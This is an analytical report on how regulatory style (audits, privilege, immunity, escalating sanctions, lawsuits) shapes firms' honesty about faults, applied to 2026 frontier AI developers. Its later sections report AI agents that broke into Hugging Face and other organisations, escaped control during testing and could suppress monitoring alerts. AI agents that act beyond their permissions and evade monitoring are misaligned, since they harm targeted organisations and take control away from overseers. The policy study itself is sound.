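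This account is plausible, but three countries are too few to test it. The two distinctions were needed to accommodate Germany, so Germany's fit with the revised theory is not much evidence for it. *The Political Economy of Voluntary Regulation* (Prakash and Potoski, 2002) offers a broader test with 67 countries. Firms were more likely to join ISO 14001 where governments enforced environmental law flexibly and were less inclined to fight or sue firms, and where consumers wanted a way to identify greener ones.

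The effect may have been strongest when the standard was new. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that countries with many environmental law firms had fewer certificates, but only up to 2000. Perhaps early adopters had to guess how courts and regulators would treat their audit reports, while later ones could see what had happened to others. American uptake never caught up, though. Lawsuits may have had a lasting effect there, or fewer customers may have asked American firms for a certificate.

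### How an audit report becomes evidence

Suppose an internal auditor at the electroplating works writes in May that the plant has been over its zinc limit since January, and that a new filter would cost $200,000. The managers put off the purchase until the next budget. In October, dead fish appear downstream and the residents sue.

In an American court, the residents' lawyers can generally demand relevant documents before the trial. The audit report gives them the date the breaches began and shows that the managers knew about them. A prosecutor could also use the report, because several American environmental laws treat a knowing violation as a crime. If the works had never done the audit, the residents would have had to find this evidence themselves.

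Firms that mean well also have reason to worry about disclosing what they find. In the early 1990s, the brewer Coors studied the fumes from its brewery in Colorado, found far more of them than anyone had assumed, and told the state. Colorado proposed a fine of about $1 million, which it later cut by more than three quarters. Coors had broken the law, but other breweries that hadn't measured their fumes presumably had too.

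Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and has a 30 percent chance of finding a fault that would cost the works $100,000 if nobody noticed it. The expected benefit is 0.3 × $100,000, or $30,000, so the audit is worth doing. Now suppose that any fault the auditor finds has a 10 percent chance of leading to a lawsuit in which the report adds $500,000 to the damages. The expected cost of the audit rises by 0.3 × 0.1 × $500,000, or $15,000, to $35,000. This is more than the expected benefit, so the works would save money by not auditing.

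A firm can also do the audit but use legal privilege to keep the results secret. American law protects confidential legal advice, so a company may have its lawyers commission the audit, or ask the auditor to report orally. Either makes it harder for technicians to learn what they need to fix. Privilege could also limit what outside auditors of AI developers see. Anthropic's agreement with METR already excludes legally privileged material, and a developer that feared lawsuits could route more of its safety work through its legal department.

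### Privilege and immunity in American states

Oregon passed the first American law to address this problem in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. The laws offered firms one of two kinds of protection, and in some states both.

An audit privilege keeps a firm's own audit findings out of court. The works could refuse to give its May report to the residents' lawyers, but it would still have to hand over any measurements its permit required. Most privilege laws withdraw the protection if the firm doesn't fix the fault reasonably quickly. An immunity law waives penalties for faults a firm finds, reports to the state and corrects. The difference matters to the people downstream because the works could use the privilege without telling anyone about the zinc, but would have to tell the state to get immunity.

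The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed audit privileges, arguing that they would keep evidence from the public and the courts, and it pressed Texas and other states to narrow their laws. A state privilege is of limited use if federal prosecutors can still get the audit report. In 1995 the agency adopted its own Audit Policy, which is closer to immunity than to a privilege. A firm that finds a violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still recover whatever the firm saved by breaking the law, so that the firm gains no advantage over rivals that obeyed it.

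The evidence on whether these laws work is mixed. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that facilities audited more in states that protected them. *Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, studied which facilities reported their own violations under the federal policy. Facilities were more likely to do so if they had immunity for what they reported, and also if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, so both protection and pressure seem to have encouraged disclosure.

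But many of the disclosures were about minor violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms reported under the policy with those the agency found. The firms' reports more often concerned paperwork and less often emissions. Firms may have been fixing serious violations without reporting them, which would be a good outcome that no database records, or they may have been unwilling to disclose anything expensive.

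In *Do environmental audits improve long-term compliance?* (2011), Evans, Liu and Stafford studied manufacturers in Michigan, a state with both privilege and immunity, and found no significant long-run effect of audits on compliance with hazardous waste rules. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit. Legal protection apparently did not lead many of the plants that most needed audits to conduct them.

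### The enforcement game

Firms hide their faults partly because they expect strict treatment, and regulators are strict partly because they expect firms to hide faults. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did.

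His example is a Californian firm that emits hydrocarbons. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rules, and the agency can be flexible about how the firm reduces its emissions or require it to follow the rules exactly. Each box shows the firm's yearly cost and how much pollution the agency prevents.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
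| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

Scholz based two of the boxes loosely on cases he had investigated. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed on production changes that reduced emissions more than the legally required scrubber (a device that cleans exhaust gas) would have, and cost much less. In another, the two sides fought in court for years. The firm finally installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as inefficiently as it could.

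The other two boxes are hypothetical. A firm might exaggerate how much its new process reduces emissions, and a flexible agency might believe the claim. Or a firm might pay for the new process, and the agency might still demand the scrubber.

The firm saves $1 million by evading, whether the agency is flexible or strict. The agency prevents 25 more tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. Each side therefore has a reason to fight, and they end up in the bottom right box, where the firm pays $1 million more and the agency prevents 25 fewer tons than under cooperation.

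*The Regulation Dilemma* (Potoski and Prakash, 2004) examines the problem for firms that set up management systems and governments that reward them for reporting their own violations. The firm must then choose whether to disclose what an audit finds. Suppose the electroplating works discovers a leaking tank. Disclosing the leak costs $200,000 if the state is lenient and $400,000 if the state uses the report to punish it. Hiding the leak costs $100,000 if the state is lenient and $300,000 if the state investigates. The works saves $100,000 by hiding the leak in either case. A certificate wouldn't change this incentive unless it changed at least one of the four costs.

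### What repeated dealing changes

A regulator and a factory usually deal with each other more than once, so each can respond to what the other did last time. The Californian agency could start out flexible, respond to an evasion with one round of strict enforcement, and become flexible again once the factory complies.

A firm that evades this year saves $1 million. If it complies next year while the agency is strict, it loses $2 million, because it pays $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion therefore loses money on average if the chance of another round is above 50 percent. The same threshold applies to the agency. It gains 25 tons this year if it tricks the firm into paying for both methods, but it loses 50 tons if the firm then evades for a round while the agency is trying to be flexible again.

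Scholz argues that an enforcement strategy must be both "vengeful and forgiving" for this to work. The firm can evade every year if the agency never retaliates, and it has nothing to gain by returning to compliance if the agency never forgives. Firms must also care enough about future inspections to give up a quick saving, and the penalties and costs must be roughly the right size.

The agency must also detect the evasion. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of another round, but the agency detects only half of evasions. The firm's expected loss is then 0.9 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $900,000, which is less than the $1 million it saves. The agency would have to detect about 56 percent of evasions to make cheating unprofitable. An honest outside auditor could raise detection to that level, which is a stronger argument for audits than any from the one-off game. A lenient auditor would make things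 worse by persuading the agency to relax.

Trust is hard to build even when both sides want it. In the Californian case that ended well, the firm had to develop its new process without formal approval, and the agency had to go along without knowing whether the firm's estimates were accurate. The agency was also wary of creating a written record. The firm sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

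Cooperation can also break down for other reasons. Inspectors from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, recalled firms that had earned lenient inspections by cooperating, then used them to break the rules undetected. Agencies may crack down on all firms after a well-publicised disaster, including those that had cooperated for years. A change of government can have a similar effect. When the Environmental Protection Agency closed Performance Track in 2009, facilities that had joined for the lighter inspections lost them, even if they had kept their promises.

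Strict enforcement after a violation is less suited to frontier AI because a single violation could do most of the harm. A year of it might get a careless factory to control its zinc pollution, but it would be a poor response to a developer that had hidden a test result on a model that then helped someone start an epidemic.

### Escalating sanctions

Scholz quotes a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would always try to break it, and the remaining 75 percent would obey as long as the threat to punish the 5 percent was convincing. A regulator that treats all firms like the worst 5 percent wastes effort and annoys the rest, but if it trusts all of them, the 75 percent may stop obeying too.

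In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to deal with all three groups. A regulator usually can't tell in advance which kind of firm it faces, so it starts with persuasion and becomes stricter only if the firm doesn't respond. If the works misses its weekly zinc tests, an inspector first explains the rule and agrees on a date for resuming the tests. If the works ignores this, the regulator issues a formal warning, then fines it, then prosecutes it, and may finally revoke its permit. When the works starts to cooperate, the inspector goes back to persuasion.

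Ayres and Braithwaite draw this as a pyramid because they expect most cases to end near the broad base. The severe penalties at the top make the polite conversations at the bottom effective. The steps in between matter just as much, because a regulator whose only penalty is closure can't credibly threaten to close a plant over a few missing tests. The plant can then ignore the regulator on small matters.

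They also saw that a friendly regulator might become too close to the industry. Their remedy was to give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue the firm if the regulator won't. This restores some of the benefits of adversarial legalism, but it also brings back the possibility of a lawsuit, and a firm that speaks frankly to its inspector may say less when the group is present.

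The EU's AI Office has powers that could form a pyramid of this kind, from requests for information up to fines and the recall of a model. Illinois has far fewer steps. Its Attorney General can sue a developer for a penalty, but the audit law has no equivalent of a formal warning or an order to fix one safeguard. Escalating step by step also takes time, so California's panel wants the state to be able to go straight to a shutdown in an emergency.

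### Promises under inspection and under threat

The best evidence against relying on goodwill comes from *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010). Short and Toffel studied a sample of American industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when facilities that promise to regulate themselves do so. They checked whether each facility's compliance practices and results improved after the promise.

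Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep promises they had made without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

Short and Toffel use managers' motivation to explain why close inspection helps and an explicit threat doesn't. They argue that some managers regulate themselves because they think it is right, and that enforcement can support or undermine this motivation. A manager who promises better checks only to avoid a fine has achieved that goal once the regulator accepts the promise. One who volunteers, and knows that inspectors will keep visiting rivals too, doesn't have to worry that careless competitors will save money by cheating.

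Selection could explain part of the result. Facilities that volunteer without a threat may already have intended to improve, in which case removing the threat from the others wouldn't make them more sincere. But selection is a harder explanation to defend for the inspection result, because regulators tend to inspect facilities they suspect of breaking rules. If anything, that should have made heavily inspected facilities look worse.

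Inspections also give firms a reason to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90 percent of the companies that did environmental audits said they did so partly to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. Without regulators, firms might have less reason to audit, even though they might also worry less about what an audit would expose them to.

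### Where uptake and honesty pull apart

Comparisons between countries suggest that more firms adopt certified systems when regulators are cooperative. Close inspection makes firms more likely to do what they promised. A government can get both benefits by inspecting often and being lenient with firms that report their own faults. The prospect of punishment for what they write down seems to deter firms, and there is no obvious reason to think that inspections themselves do.

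The two aims conflict over how to treat a fault that a firm has found. Suppose the fine for a fault is $200,000 if the state discovers it and $20,000 if the firm reports and corrects it. If the state discovers 5 percent of hidden faults, hiding one costs $10,000 on average, so even a 90 percent discount isn't enough to make the firm report it. If the state discovers 20 percent, hiding one costs $40,000 on average, and the firm is better off reporting it. Dropping the fine for reported faults would lead firms to report at either rate, but they would then have less reason to prevent faults. This is probably why leniency without inspection leads firms to report so many paperwork faults.

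Giving AI developers immunity for faults they report and correct would therefore be safer than giving them a privilege. Suppose a developer's testers discover that a filter on dangerous biology questions is easy to bypass. A privilege would let the developer keep the finding from a court and tell nobody, whereas under an immunity rule it would have to tell the regulator and repair the filter to escape the penalty. Injured people could still sue if the immunity covered only state penalties, but a developer that feared their lawsuits might stay silent.

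A government can also require audits and disclosure instead of relying on firms to volunteer them. Rechtschaffen (2000) favours a reformed version of deterrence that combines enforcement with compulsory disclosure, more flexible penalties, and more help for firms that want to comply. Compulsory audits like those in Illinois go further, because a developer can no longer protect itself by choosing not to look for problems.

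A developer can still choose its promises carefully, since it writes the framework that the Illinois auditor checks. If it promises to stop 95 percent of dangerous requests, it may have to explain a result of 91 percent. The auditor would find it much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards." The threat of a lawsuit could make frameworks vaguer even as it makes developers follow them more closely, unless the state sets a minimum for what frameworks must contain.

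## How AI developers have responded to different kinds of pressure

Most research on regulatory style concerns factories. AI developers have recently faced voluntary pledges, negotiated rules and lawsuits, all within about two years. Finding out what the developers did in response is much harder than finding out what they said.

### The White House Accord and other promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control. Each company should:

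1. monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment
2. have an internal team check that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls again
4. have an independent committee of its board read the auditors' reports and make sure the company acts on them

The accord has no penalties and no federal agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no auditors and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit. The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

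On 2 October, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were beginning to adopt the framework. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI fit the third layer, but both companies had promised them about two weeks before the signing, so the accord can't have prompted those promises and at most made them harder to abandon.

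OpenAI also already had something like the fourth layer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. He signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It's hard to know how much the other four signatories have changed, because the accord doesn't require them to tell anyone.

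A developer can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge and said the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Critics could complain, but nobody could fine Anthropic for changing its own policy. An auditor checking Anthropic against its framework today would use the new text.

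Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, since a developer that slows down together with its rivals doesn't fall behind. They suggest that competition limits what a developer will promise to do alone.

### Who signed the European Code

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must still comply with the AI Act. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

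Meta said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI thought the other two chapters would harm innovation and called the copyright rules overreach. Google signed despite worrying that the Code could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets.

xAI's conduct in California fits what it said in Europe. In December 2025, it sued to block a state law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). It seems to mind safety commitments less than revealing its data.

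Meta's position is harder to interpret. It refused to sign a code with legal consequences but later signed an accord that has none. This could mean that Meta prefers commitments it can break without legal penalty. But the two decisions were 14 months apart, with a series of serious incidents in between, so Meta may also have changed its mind.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their first incidents before they told the public. This is a point in favour of negotiated rules, but signing the Code may have made little difference, because the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents whether or not they sign.

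### From SB 1047 to a federal audit duty

Developers' positions on audits have changed considerably since 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required the largest developers to undergo third-party safety audits and build in an emergency shutdown, and it would have clarified their liability for harm. Several, but not all, of the largest developers fiercely opposed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it could hold back innovation.

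| Measure | Outside audits | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Compulsory | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI supported it. |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | None required | Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead. |
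| SB 813, signed in September 2026 | Voluntary | OpenAI backed a system for accrediting verifiers. |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 | Compulsory for large developers | OpenAI supported the requirement for independent verification. |

SB 53, a compromise that followed the veto of SB 1047, requires developers to publish safety frameworks but not to have them audited. SB 813 places no duty on developers. Both were therefore easier to support than SB 1047, and a developer's support for either bill doesn't show that it would accept a compulsory audit.

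OpenAI's position on the federal bill is stronger evidence. After a meeting in Congress on 14 September 2026, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had made clear that "we can support" the verification requirement. Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026), summarising a report by Politico, describes this as the first time OpenAI had backed a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI endorsed the plan for third-party safety reviews but not the whole bill.

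OpenAI endorsed a requirement that would bind it as well as other developers. The endorsement also fits its argument against SB 1047 that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate these risks. The federal bill's ban on new state audit duties could also appeal to a company facing several different state laws. Congress could test how much OpenAI values the audits themselves by keeping the verification requirement and dropping the ban on state rules.

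### Investigations of OpenAI

OpenAI was in legal trouble before its agents attacked Hugging Face. In June 2026, Florida sued it over harm to ChatGPT users. On 12 June, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for documents on subjects such as health data, minors and how it keeps users engaged, according to Lyn (2026), *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*.

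The attack brought a second set of demands. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the incident (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August (the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, and Bonta announced a formal investigation. Bonta also said that month that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

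On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC often settles such cases by requiring outside assessments, so this adversarial investigation could lead to the kind of audit that others want to negotiate.

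Requiring an audit wouldn't guarantee a good one. Under a 2012 settlement with the FTC, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC, which Facebook chose and paid, found the company's controls effective for 2015 to 2017, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a private nonprofit, also sued OpenAI on 29 September, the day of the accord, claiming that the company knew its agents were out of control (Atkins, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, 2026). Florida's attorney general went back to court to request an order against developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails" (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, 2026). If a judge granted it, OpenAI would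 need an outsider's approval to keep developing new models, which goes further than the Illinois audit law.

### California's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. His complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. Its other claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it put a considerable number of people at risk.

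The complaint has a good deal to say about disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI:

- told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had made public
- discouraged employees from speaking up about safety and obstructed the state's investigation, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)
- assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped
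- answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major developer has identified. He said the company had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The two sides disagree about the facts, including how fully OpenAI cooperated, and no court has ruled on the claims.

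IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure of 80 counts cases OpenAI reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions about the incidents (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

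California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. It could count many more violations, such as one for each person misled. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and test its models safely, either of which could cost the company far more.

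### Which came first, disclosure or legal threat

The dates show some disclosures before any known legal demand about the incidents, and others after several.

| 2026 | Disclosure | Legal step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in | |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests | |
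| By 4 August | | 15 attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve evidence |
| 24 August | | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood staff publish theirs | |
| By 6 September | | California opens a formal investigation |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes rules for disclosing incidents | |
| Late September | OpenAI discloses unexpected activity on US government websites | |
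| 29–30 September | | The nonprofit sues, and California serves a subpoena |
| Early October | OpenAI reports that internal agents could disable monitoring | |
| 16 November | OpenAI announces its embedded assessments | California sues |

OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after establishing that its agents were probably responsible, and about two weeks before the attorneys general wrote to the company. But Hugging Face had already reported the break-in and OpenAI could hardly expect the cause to stay secret, so the quick announcement doesn't show what OpenAI would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

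Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that developers sometimes volunteer bad news. It came before any publicly known legal demand to Anthropic over those incidents. But some of the incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, when every developer had reason to expect questions.

Reuters notes that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A delay can mean that a developer kept quiet or that it didn't know. California's complaint covers both possibilities by accusing OpenAI of ignoring or missing the signs. Fear of lawsuits could explain why a developer keeps quiet, but not why it fails to notice an incident. To distinguish the two, an investigator would need to know when someone at the company first saw the evidence.

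State law gave OpenAI little reason to report sooner. As Jefferson Public Radio explains, SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A company would probably not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

In its September rules, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later, Bonta disclosed that OpenAI had told his office of more incidents than it had published. OpenAI may not count every loss of control as a reportable incident, or may still have been reviewing some of the cases. Either way, the public learned the higher number because the state investigated and sued.

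### Whether lawsuits have made OpenAI disclose less

OpenAI has kept publishing unflattering findings despite lawsuits. In early October, within about a week of the nonprofit's suit and California's subpoena, it reported that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. About a month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta then used both findings against OpenAI in the complaint. That gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to question whether its next report should be as frank.

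Publishing also helps OpenAI defend itself. It responded to the nonprofit's suit by citing its technical report, its decision to slow development and a model it had held back. A developer facing lawsuits may therefore publish polished reports that show it acting responsibly while keeping detailed records private. Bonta describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas similarly. If he is right, litigation has made OpenAI less open with the state but has not obviously reduced what it publishes.

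The Unfair Competition Law punishes misleading statements, so it could lead developers to promise less, as the Illinois audit law could. Readers would at least see fewer false assurances.

Employees are another source of information, and Bonta's claim that OpenAI discouraged them from speaking up is among the more serious in his complaint. CalMatters reports that two days after he filed it, California's expert panel recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Such protection would help investigators learn about incidents even if a developer's lawyers advised it to say nothing.

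### What would tell the explanations apart

The evidence covers a handful of companies, and most of the disclosures fall within five months. Too much happened at once to attribute the companies' responses to any one kind of pressure. In the first half of September, California opened its investigation, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators and backed a federal audit requirement. OpenAI may have been responding to regulators, its main rival, public alarm or what it had learned from the attack.

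Disclosure times would help if developers recorded when they discovered each incident. Suppose OpenAI took an average of 60 days to disclose an incident before California sued and 90 days afterwards, while Anthropic went from 50 days to 55. OpenAI's delay would have grown 25 days more than Anthropic's, which would suggest that the lawsuit made OpenAI more cautious. If both delays grew by 30 days, something affecting the whole industry would be a better explanation. With so few incidents, one unusually complicated case could distort the result.

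Researchers could also compare incident reports by counting how often they name the model, give the date of discovery and explain who could have stopped the agents. If OpenAI's reports became vaguer after November and those of developers that hadn't been sued did not, lawsuits would be the likely cause.

The accord's effect is simpler to test. Before the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly promised embedded evaluators, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had not. If those four hire outside auditors, give them real access and publish the auditors' findings before any law requires it, that would be decent evidence that the accord matters. If they act only after Congress or a state requires it, the change would be mostly due to the law.

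The best evidence may come from the lawsuits. California's lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal emails, which could show when staff first discussed an incident and why they decided to disclose it or wait. A July email in which staff argued for disclosure because users deserved to know would support a different explanation from an August email in which they warned that the attorneys general would find out anyway. The public will see these emails only if the case gets far enough and the court doesn't seal them. A settlement could keep most of them private.
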